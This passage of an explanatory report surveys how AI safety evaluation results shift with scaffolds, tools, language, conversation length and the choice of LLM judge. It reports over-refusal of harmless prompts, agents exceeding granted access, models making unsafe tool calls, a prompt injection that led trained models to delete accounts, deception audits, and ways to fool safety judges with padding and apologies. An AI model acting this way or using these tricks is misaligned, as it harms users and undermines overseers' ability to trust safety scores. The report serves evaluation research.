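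Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before he collected the data. His first set of sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge, such as whether the model uses self-attention, so he kept it as a control and registered a new set. The October 2026 version of the paper analyses 60,112 scored answers.

With direct access, 75.9% of answers were safe. Map-reduce lowered that share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), to 68.6%. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were each 0.8 points below direct access, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as too small to matter.

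The 7.3-point drop depends on the mix of questions. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, barely changed sycophancy scores and raised refusal benchmark scores by 8.4. If all four benchmarks counted equally, the drop would be just under 5 points. Three quarters of the refusal benchmark's prompts are harmless, so a scaffold that makes models refuse less of everything will usually score better, even though they also refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless prompts, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 also refused only 83.2% of unsafe ones, down from 94.4%.

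The multi-agent scaffold also had a large effect on some questions, despite its near-zero average. Its critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, while accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on those whose passage doesn't. The critic's instructions included looking for bias, and the models apparently became too cautious.

A follow-up experiment supports that reading. Gringras ran 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions through a chain that always made the same four calls, and varied only the forcefulness of the instruction to check for bias or misconceptions. The most forceful wording lowered every model's BBQ score, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2), and raised every TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. The mildest wording changed no BBQ score by more than 4 points. Since the questions, format and scoring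 stayed the same, the wording, not the number of calls, changed the models' behaviour.

### What the workers never saw

Missing answer options explain the drop under map-reduce. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and splitting up a question usually removes its list of answers. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original inputs, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to convert their replies into a letter.

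He then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Together the models had given 854 safe answers with direct access and 681 under map-reduce. With the options restored they gave 784, recovering about 60% of the loss. Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its own loss and Llama 4 recovered none. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the missing options. Asking the models to reason at length without splitting the question changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, which rules out long reasoning alone as the cause.

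Some map-reduce products would keep the answer options. In a small test with DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, gave its workers the original question and lowered accuracy by only 4 points. A company would therefore need to check what its own workers receive before applying the 7.3-point figure to its product.

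Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points because large changes in individual models cancelled out. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which five models answered 70 of the sycophancy questions with and without answer options.

| Model | Direct access, 500 questions | Map-reduce, same questions | With options, 70 questions | Open-ended, same 70 |
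|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

Opus fell by 16.8 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose by 18.8 on the same questions. Opus went from first place to third, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 38 points to 16. A developer could not have told from the average how its own model had changed.

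Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. About half of those Opus wrote mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and Opus resisted the user in 18.7% of these cases, against 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4's sub-questions mentioned them in about a quarter of cases, and it resisted in 12.4% of those, against 35.8% of the rest. Map-reduce may help when the splitting removes the user's views and harm when it passes them on. But Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the questions in the two groups differ.

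### Answer format and scoring

The separate experiment covered 220 questions in all, including two sets that don't measure safety. Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
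| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the question format moved scores on the three safety benchmarks by roughly 5 to 20 points. It also changed which model looked least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 with answer options to Opus without them.

Some of this must come from the model's behaviour, because a model that sees no list has to write its own answer. But the scoring changed along with the format. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, and a language model judged the replies in the open-ended one. A judge that was lenient about everything would also have raised the scores on the two controls, but those scores didn't rise. The judge could still have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on general knowledge, since each benchmark had its own judging instructions. The 19.6 points therefore measure the change in format and scoring together.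 The open-ended score is still the better guide for choosing a chatbot, because chatbot users rarely supply a list of lettered answers.

Scoring rules also affected other results. The program could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce, and Gringras counted these as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's fall on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. An earlier analysis had detected refusals by keywords, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The share of sub-calls that leaked information they should have withheld was 39.3% by keywords and 4.4% according to the judge.

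### How much survives re-analysis

Gringras tested his conclusions with two specification curves. The main one has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways to treat unreadable answers. In all 18, map-reduce significantly reduced the odds of a safe answer, to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds with direct access. In the wider, exploratory curve, map-reduce was significantly harmful in 233 of the 256 specifications that include it. The multi-agent scaffold's effect is less stable. It was slightly harmful in the main analysis but significantly beneficial in about three quarters of the specifications in the wider curve.

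The registered plan for the curves listed 29 analytic choices, which were expected to yield 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. Even so, neither curve could vary the answer format, because the main data contain each question in only one format. A curve also doesn't catch bugs. While testing commercial frameworks, Gringras read the raw answers and found that his program was treating the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Fixing this cut the gap between two of the frameworks from 48 points to 15.

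He also asked whether an average over all benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models reliably. The usual measure is the generalizability coefficient:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(error))

V(model) is the variance of the models' true average scores, and V(error) is the variance due to the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. G ranges from 0, where the ranking is due entirely to that choice, to 1, where a different choice would give the same ranking. Gringras estimates G = 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. His figures imply that the models' true averages differ by about 2.6 points (one standard deviation), while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points.

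That interval is too wide to show whether composite scores are reliable. It comes from only five models, and the estimate depends heavily on which tests and method are used. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy test and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. Still, a developer that wants to base a launch decision on such an average has to show that it is reliable, and these results don't show that. Gringras projects that even 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G only to 0.51.

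He had published an earlier account of the same project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and several of its numbers have since changed:

| Result | Earlier account | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop under map-reduce | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Format difference on BBQ | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Answers that resist the user, direct access | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| G, with interval | 0.000 (0 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0 to 0.879) |

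The sycophancy average rose because Gringras removed 2,000 answers that he had attributed to Gemini 3 Pro but that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On BBQ, the open-ended score is 99.2% in both versions, so the correction affects only the multiple-choice score. The rule for extracting the answer letter can easily make that much difference. Taking the last letter in a reply raised Llama 4's BBQ score in one set-up from 76.7% to 93.0%. The headline number still stands, but Gringras now interprets it more cautiously. The earlier version said that the scaffold effect was really a format effect and that no composite score had any reliability. The October version accepts that the data cannot separate format from reasoning or prove that the reliability is zero.

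The study is also limited because Gringras worked alone and built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. With Opus excluded from the results, the drop under map-reduce is 5.6 points and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. His scaffolds are simpler than most commercial ones. All four benchmarks measure proxies, so the results don't show how scaffolds affect deliberate deception or the help models give with weapons or hacking.

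### When new facts reverse the right answer

A deployed model also has to react when the situation changes. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested this with pairs of scenarios that offer the same actions and differ only in an added update. In one example, a process on a file server is writing a lot of data, and a scheduled compression job explains it, so the right action is to log it and wait. In the updated version, the process has overwritten over 4,000 files in 90 seconds and is adding ".locked" to their names. Waiting would now let ransomware keep overwriting files, so the right action is to stop the process.

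Their main metric is the Brittle Safety Rate:

BSR = P(model keeps the old action after the update | model chose it before the update)

The metric covers only scenarios that the model got right at first, and it counts a failure only when the model sticks to its original choice. If the model switches to a different wrong action, the metric does not rise.

Choi and Kwon ran 12 models on 351 scenarios from PacifAIst, a benchmark of dilemmas about an AI's survival, its goals and scarce resources. BSR averaged 32.4%, ranging from 16.2% for Qwen3-32B to 77.6% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. On two sets of everyday reasoning questions with similar updates, BSR averaged 15.1%. Every model was more brittle on the safety scenarios, though the difference for Qwen3-32B was less than a percentage point.

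A high ordinary score did not rule out brittleness. On the resource dilemmas, all 12 models chose correctly at least 91% of the time before the update, but their BSRs ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, the most brittle, had the second-highest ordinary score. In this category, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.6 between the two measures, so models with better ordinary scores tended to be more brittle, although Choi and Kwon say the measures are uncorrelated. Twelve models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

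The models had usually read the update. In a sample of 121 written failures, ten of the eleven models mentioned it every time, and about three quarters of the failures included a statement that the model would refuse that kind of action in any situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed for another reason, treating the update as a possible fabrication or manipulation in two thirds of its failures, compared with 3% for the other capable models.

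So the behaviour is real, but it may not always be a fault. The update is only text in a prompt, and an attacker who wanted the model to kill a process could write the same text. Choi and Kwon acknowledge this and warn that lowering the BSR could make a model easier to manipulate. They reply that Claude showed no such suspicion on everyday questions, and that similar failures occurred when the updates were sensor readings. The sensor result only partly answers the concern, because a false reading could also fool the model. A developer should therefore report the BSR alongside a test with false updates, where sticking to the original action is correct.

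BSR scores also depend on which model wrote the updates. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original updates, and human reviewers accepted 94.3% of a sample. When Choi and Kwon had a GPT model rewrite 51 scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro's BSR rose by 11.1 points, but Claude remained the most brittle of the four leading models they compared.

Safety filters have a related problem when they judge an action without its context. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 further scenarios in which doing nothing is harmful, and gave three filters the proposed action but not the situation. The filters caught none of the 24. A language-model judge that was also given the situation caught all of them. An action such as "log and wait" looks harmless on its own, so a filter's catch rate on visibly dangerous commands is a poor guide to whether it will catch harmful inaction.

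### Tools

Experiments with tools give the clearest evidence of a change in behaviour. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests while introducing tools step by step. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with the tools needed to carry them out. On average, the models refused 92% of requests in plain chat and 94% when a system prompt encouraged tool use but offered no tools. When the models could see the tools but had to answer in words, they refused 69%, or 77% if the system prompt did not tell them to call one. When the prompt told them to carry out the task, they refused 53%.

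The scoring method changed between conditions, as in Gringras's format experiment. A judge scored the chat replies, while a program checked the other conditions for calls to the relevant tools. But the program produced both the 69% and the 53%, so at least 16 of the 39 points can't come from the change of scorer. The change may even hide part of the effect, because a model that complied in words without calling the tool would presumably count as refusing.

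The models' ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of requests in chat and 9.6% when told to act. Ministral-3-8B was the least safe model in chat, where it refused 72.5%. With tools it refused 45.4%, more than Qwen3-32B, which had refused 96.8% in chat. A buyer who used chat refusals to choose a model for an agent could easily pick the wrong one.

Other experiments also show that models can refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), one model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot, but only 3% once its input included an agent role, instructions and tool descriptions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, reports that models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they refused in chat. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat, this reversed only a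 minority of the unsafe calls in four of five models, so a weaker signal can't fully explain the gap.

A scaffold can also make refusals more common. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused 0% of harmful tasks in a basic agent set-up and over 90% once the scaffold added a safety check and an explicit option to refuse. The 0% partly reflects how refusals were measured, since the basic set-up gave the models no refusal mechanism. But GPT-4o's score for harm done also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07, so the new scaffold did change what the model did.

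However, a model can refuse less often without causing more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without the software of existing science agents. In one test, an automated attack kept rewording harmful requests to GPT-5.5. When the model ran inside a chemistry agent, its refusal rate fell from 80% to 6%, and the attack success rate rose from 2% to 60%. In another test, GPT-6-Luna received the requests directly. Inside an agent called DrugAgent, its refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, but harmful success also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. An evaluator who counted only refusals would report a collapse in safety in both tests, although harmful success rose only in the first.

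Even a perfect count of refusals would miss another kind of harm. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, point out that an agent can complete a permitted task with more access than the user granted, for example by using a tool that covers a whole account when the task requires only one folder. A score based on refusing and complying would be the same whether or not the agent exceeded its access. To detect the difference, an evaluator would have to record what access the user had granted, which is unnecessary in a chat benchmark.

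### Training after the test

Li and Zhao also discuss models trained further to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They take their figures from earlier studies. On a standard benchmark, one such model rejected over 90% of attacks. In agent tasks, however, such models failed at the first step in 47% to 77% of harmless cases, compared with 3% for the original model. In one group of attacks, the instructions were to delete an account as part of a supposed quality check. The original model refused, but the trained model deleted the account 78% of the time.

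Li and Zhao argue that the training teaches models to react to suspicious words, so they refuse harmless tasks that contain such words and miss attacks that don't. That explanation fits the numbers, and failing at the first step clearly reflects the model's behaviour, because the agent had not yet read any outside material. But their position paper selects cases to support an argument, and all the cases involve one kind of training. They show that a safety score can become misleading after further training, but not how often this happens with ordinary fine-tuning, such as when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

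### Language

The effect of language seems to depend heavily on the model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on a multilingual testing exercise, finds that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap varies with the type of harm. People checked the automated judge's labels and corrected those they disagreed with, so errors by the judge are a less likely cause of the gap.

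*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested the same 190 harmful behaviours in nine versions of the prompt, changing which part was in another language. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% in all nine versions, a difference of about four behaviours. A Mistral model's refusal rate varied more. The comparison is useful because two prompts can contain the same mix of languages but differ in whether the harmful request is in English. Those versions also differ in how much text is translated, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of which part is translated.

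Models may also refuse harmless questions more often in some languages. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English and 2% in Zulu (8 of 400 answers). *IndicSafe* (2026) reports much larger differences. An older Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates. If a model refuses this often, a lower refusal rate after better training in Punjabi might be an improvement.

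### Conversation length

Longer conversations are harder to test with fixed items, because what the user says next depends on what the model just said. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, uses a second language model to play the user and put pressure on the companion. It generates 1,300 one-turn dialogues, then generates new dialogues of three, five and seven turns. The characters and scenarios stay the same across lengths, but the user's exact words can vary.

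They report the attack success rate at each dialogue length, with one label per dialogue. As with repeated requests, this rate can rise even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, about 30% of seven-turn dialogues would contain at least one unsafe reply. That 30% matters to someone running a companion app, but a researcher testing whether sustained pressure makes the model more likely to reply unsafely has to compare the rate per reply.

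*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) studies this decline directly, using a simulated user who keeps pursuing the same harmful goal. Models that were safe on the first turn did not always stay safe. The researchers do not attribute this to length alone, because persistence and length increased together. A judge that reads the whole conversation may also become stricter as the user's messages get worse, so they compared its labels with labels based on single turns. To separate the effect of length from that of persistence, they would also need equally long conversations in which the user stays harmless until the last message.

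## Experiments that change how behaviour is scored

Every deployment experiment compares scores, which depend on the scoring method as well as the model. Suppose a chatbot's answers are judged acceptable in 80% of conversations under one system prompt and 70% under another. If using a different judge can move either figure by 15 points, the 10-point gap shows little until someone checks that it remains with another judge. An error that affected both figures equally would cancel out, but new prompts, tools and languages also change how answers look, which affects judges' scores. Rescoring saved conversations shows how large that effect can be.

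### One audit, scored several ways

In *ASSERT*, published in August 2026, Microsoft researchers used their pipeline to measure how often GPT-5.5 deceives users in conversation. They left intent out of their definition of deception because a transcript can't show it. They counted the model as deceptive if it gave a materially wrong impression of the facts supplied with the scenario, or claimed more certainty or evidence than those facts supported.

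The rubric has ten criteria. Six describe bad behaviour, such as inventing a source or claiming to have run code, and four describe good behaviour that some situations call for, such as admitting uncertainty. The researchers crossed the six bad behaviours with four situations: the user relies on the answer, states something false, points out a contradiction or asks for an official account. Grok 4.3 wrote five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in all, then played the user for six turns. GPT-5.5 judged the conversations. A conversation complies only if it meets every criterion that applies, and 82% complied in the baseline run.

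This all-or-nothing rule affects the rate by itself. If the judge wrongly marks a failure on each criterion with probability a, and k criteria apply, the probability that a flawless conversation fails is:

1 − (1 − a)^k

If a judge wrongly fails each of ten criteria 2% of the time, 18% of flawless conversations would fail, the same share that failed in the baseline run. This calculation assumes independent errors, and the researchers did not measure their judge's real error rate, so the baseline failures may well be genuine. But a developer who splits a rubric into finer criteria can expect a lower compliance rate from the same model.

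The researchers then reran the audit without changing anything, to find its noise floor, the variation that remains when every choice stays the same. After that they changed one choice at a time:

| What changed | Conversations | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (judged five more times) | Same | 81–83% |
| Nothing (three reruns) | New | 82–87% |
| Judge: Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 | Same | 80%, 82% or 95% |
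| Evidence needed for a failure: any plausible sign, or only unambiguous proof | Same | About 80%, or over 90% |
| Simulated user: GPT-5.5 instead of Grok 4.3 | New | Over 90% |

The researchers treat any movement within the 82–87% range as chance. Three reruns are too few to estimate that range precisely, and they all used the same 120 scenarios, so chance variation would probably be larger with a new set of scenarios.

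Changing the judge and changing the evidence standard each moved the rate by 10 points or more on identical text, so those shifts can't come from the model's behaviour. The effect of changing the simulated user is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.5 may have behaved better with the new user, or the new user may have given it fewer openings to deceive.

Judges that report similar rates can still disagree about which conversations fail. The rates from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were only two points apart, but the two judges disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. Opus more often flagged mild concessions under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual lapses. When asked for one overall verdict instead of ten, both judges reported 84% compliance and still disagreed on 20 conversations.

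The researchers also ran the same scenarios on Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and had all three models judge all three sets of conversations:

| Judge | Compliance of GPT-5.5 | Compliance of Opus 4.7 | Compliance of Grok 4.3 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% | GPT-5.5, Opus, Grok |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% | Opus, GPT-5.5, Grok |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% | Opus, Grok, GPT-5.5 |

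The three judges do not all rank the three models in the same order. GPT-5.5 beats Opus by 18 points when GPT-5.5 is the judge and loses by 17 when Opus is the judge. Opus beats Grok under all three judges, by 14, 30 and 2 points, but a 2-point lead amounts to only two or three conversations.

In the table, judges also seem to favour their own models. After adjusting for each judge's average strictness and each model's average performance, every judge rates its own model 10 to 12 points higher than expected. Grok's excess is mostly an artefact, since it passes nearly everything it judges. The other two judges may simply apply different definitions of deception, each matching what that model was trained to avoid.

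The choice of judge also changed which behaviour scored worst. All three models did worst on false assertions when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on giving in to pressure over several turns when Grok was. A developer trying to fix its model's worst behaviour would therefore work on a different problem depending on the judge.

Deception may be unusually hard to define, so the researchers repeated a smaller version of the analysis on three other concepts. For crisis response, the rate differed by more than 30 points between worst-case prompts and a naturalistic mixture, compared with 8 points when the rule for combining failed criteria changed. The 30-point difference may reflect a real difference in behaviour, since the prompts changed. Results for the portrayal of disability showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The rate for guessing users' sensitive attributes moved by no more than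 about 6 points under any change of judge, scoring rule or situation. However, rates for its individual criteria ranged from 0% to 50%, so the stable average covered very different behaviours.

### Style and apologies

Judges can also respond to the style of an answer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the old labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. Four safety judges coped well with the bullet points, but the stories changed their results:

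| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | Share counted as harmful, original | Share counted as harmful, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 30% | 17% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 54% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates, and the correct figure in both is 50%. A company that used the HarmBench judge to compare a plain chatbot with a role-play app could measure a 16-point drop in harmful answers even if the two were equally harmful. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 50 harmful examples, but the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, or 12 more missed examples.

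Deliberate attempts to fool the judges had a larger effect. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers, but it missed every harmful answer when Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each one. Its accuracy on ordinary answers therefore did not predict its accuracy under attack.

Apologies can mislead judges that compare two answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 judges an answer and a copy of it that began with an apology. The harmful content, if any, was the same in both, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net win rate of 97%. Command R favoured the original answer, with a net win rate of −49% for the apologetic copy, and the larger Command R Plus was close to neutral.

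The effect shrinks when the two answers come from different models, as they would in a real comparison. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing which answer came first changed it by up to 29. Longer wording had little effect. These judges date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but the study also found that judges that agreed more with people were not reliably more resistant to such cues. Developers usually choose a judge by its agreement with people, which doesn't test whether it scores harm or politeness.

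### Judges that mean different things by "safe"

Judges sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to style. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in six languages. Some answers concerned violence, crime and similar topics, and others gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. The judges assessed each answer on six criteria, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal.

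The judges' verdicts on the safety of the English advice matched 74% of the time. Two judges that each called 95% of answers safe at random would match about 90% of the time, so the researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha for the safety of the advice was −0.04 in English and no higher than −0.01 in any language. For the safety of the violence-related answers, it ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French.

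Much of the disagreement on advice came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The study has no human labels, so it can't show that Haiku was wrong, and many financial regulators might agree with Haiku. A "safety rate" for a financial chatbot could therefore depend more on the choice of judge than on the chatbot.

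The judges agreed much better on whether an answer to a violence-related prompt was a refusal, with an alpha of about 0.9 in every language. Refusal rates on openly harmful requests are therefore a safer choice than general safety ratings for comparing languages. Even a single judge can rate an answer differently after translation. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe although it lacked them too.

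### False differences between models and attacks

A judge that was equally strict on every model would not change their ranking. The position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) compared two popular judges on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The StrongREJECT judge gave lower attack success rates than the HarmBench judge, as its stricter definition would suggest. But the gap was uneven, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even among models derived from the same base model.

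Having people check an automated judge's ratings changed the conclusion of a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful prompts, the judge rated about 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's. Beyer and colleagues, who read these numbers off a published chart, calculate that chance alone would produce such a gap about 4 times in 1,000. When people checked the answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more. OpenAI's paper also used larger internal datasets, and Beyer and colleagues accept its overall findings.

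Repeated attempts give judges more chances to make mistakes. One attack, best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the answer a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded failure in 1,000 attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for this problem. People read 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, produced by four open-weight models under five attacks, and judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four judges other than StrongREJECT, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, were on average only slightly better than chance. This is a harsh test because StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in it, and other judges probably find the same answers difficult. The four judges may do much better on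 ordinary chat than on these suspicious-looking answers from attacks.

### Juries of judges

A common remedy is to use several judges and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is:

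n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between the judges' errors, r, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. The panel got 72.0% right and its best member got 71.8%, but on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

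This result is limited as evidence about safety because the questions were about language, and because a developer can identify the best judge only with human labels, which it may not have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

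Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used safety questions to test a jury of three judges chosen partly for their opposing biases. The jury was much less sensitive to apologies and answer order than most single judges, though not immune. Their juries also matched human labels about as well as the best single judges. Choosing judges for their known biases seems to help more than just adding judges.

However, a jury's single score still depends on which judges are on it, so it can't settle what deception or safe advice means. In the Microsoft audit, a majority vote of the three judges would put GPT-5.5's compliance between 87% and 92%, because only 10 to 16 conversations could have had two votes against them. That is higher than the figure from two of the three judges, and replacing Grok, which is lenient, with a stricter model would lower it.

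### Human calibration

Another remedy is to have people label a sample, estimate how often the judge errs and correct the full result. If p is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, the corrected rate is:

α = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the judge formula from the start of the report, solved for the true rate. For the two equally vulnerable systems that scored 0.46 and 0.60, it gives the correct rate of 0.50 for both, but it needs separate error rates for each system. Using the average of their error rates instead gives 0.38 and 0.62, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of sharing one calibration between models.

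The labels must also come from the same kind of answers as those being scored. If a tester calibrated the HarmBench judge on the plain answers in *Know Thy Judge* and then applied it to the stories, the corrected share of harmful answers would be 26%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 39%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a corrected estimate with confidence intervals. It says the estimate stays unbiased when test and calibration data differ, under what it calls a mild assumption about the judge. The change of style here triples the judge's misses, which is a reason to check that assumption before relying on the estimate.

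Calibration takes many labels. For the first of the two equally vulnerable systems, labelling 50 successful and 50 failed attacks would leave an uncertainty of about 13 points either way from the correction alone, and reducing that to 4 points would take about 1,000 labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes to get more from a small sample by assuming that the judge's error rates fall within a plausible range. The 100 manual checks that Beyer and colleagues recommend for each new attack or defence are enough to reveal a badly broken judge, but too few to confirm a 10-point difference.

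Despite its cost, calibration is the best-supported remedy here, because it compares the judge with an external reference. It corrects errors in applying a definition, but the people who write the labelling instructions still have to choose that definition.

### Published specifications

The Microsoft pipeline stores every choice in a file, including the rubric, the judge, the simulated user and the number of turns. Another team can then change one choice and reuse the rest. The researchers traced a 15-point shift to the judge this way.

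Publishing the scoring choices does not make them good. The researchers expect a more detailed rubric to bring the judges closer together, but say that this agreement would reflect the choices written into the rubric. They also kept the definition of deception fixed. In preliminary work, some models drafted much narrower definitions than others, so the full range of defensible deception rates is probably wider than the specification curve shows.

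### When a difference counts

The audit suggests, as a working rule, that a difference between two models or deployments counts only if it is larger than the change caused by switching to another reasonable scoring method. The researchers say a smaller gap should probably not decide a release.

The rule works best when testers apply it to the gap itself. In the example with the two system prompts, suppose a second judge gives 95% and 85% instead of 80% and 70%. Both rates move by 15 points, but the gap stays at 10, so the change of judge is no reason to dismiss it. The opposite happened when Opus replaced GPT-5.5 as judge. GPT-5.5's own rate moved by only 2 points, but its gap to Opus moved by 35. Testers should therefore recompute the gap under each alternative and check that it keeps its direction and stays above the noise floor.

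By this standard, the Microsoft audit doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is more or less deceptive than Opus 4.7. Opus's lead over Grok 4.3 comes closer to meeting the standard but falls below the noise floor with the most lenient judge. Scoring is less of a concern for the experiments with tools in the previous section. Rodríguez and colleagues measured their 16-point fall in refusals with the same program in both conditions, which only checked for tool calls.

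Someone who dislikes a finding could add judges until it disappears. Grok 4.3 flagged only 11 of the 360 conversations in the audit, and a judge that flagged none would reduce every gap to zero. As with a specification curve, the result depends on which alternatives count as reasonable. Testers can narrow the choice by admitting only judges that pass a check fixed in advance, such as catching most of a set of conversations in which people have confirmed that the model misstated the facts. The Microsoft audit had no such check, so it can't show whether Grok is too lenient or GPT-5.5 too strict.

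A developer can also abuse the rule in the other direction, by choosing alternatives that are bound to agree. If ten judges' errors are as closely related as those in Kohli's panel, passing with all ten is closer to passing with two or three independent judges.

Two systems may still differ in safety when a comparison between them fails the rule. A researcher may reasonably pursue a promising defence before every judge agrees that it works, and Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning has often progressed with flawed metrics. A regulator worried about help with weapons might act on the strictest credible judge's verdict, because waiting for agreement could do more harm than a false alarm.

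## Comparisons across models of different capability

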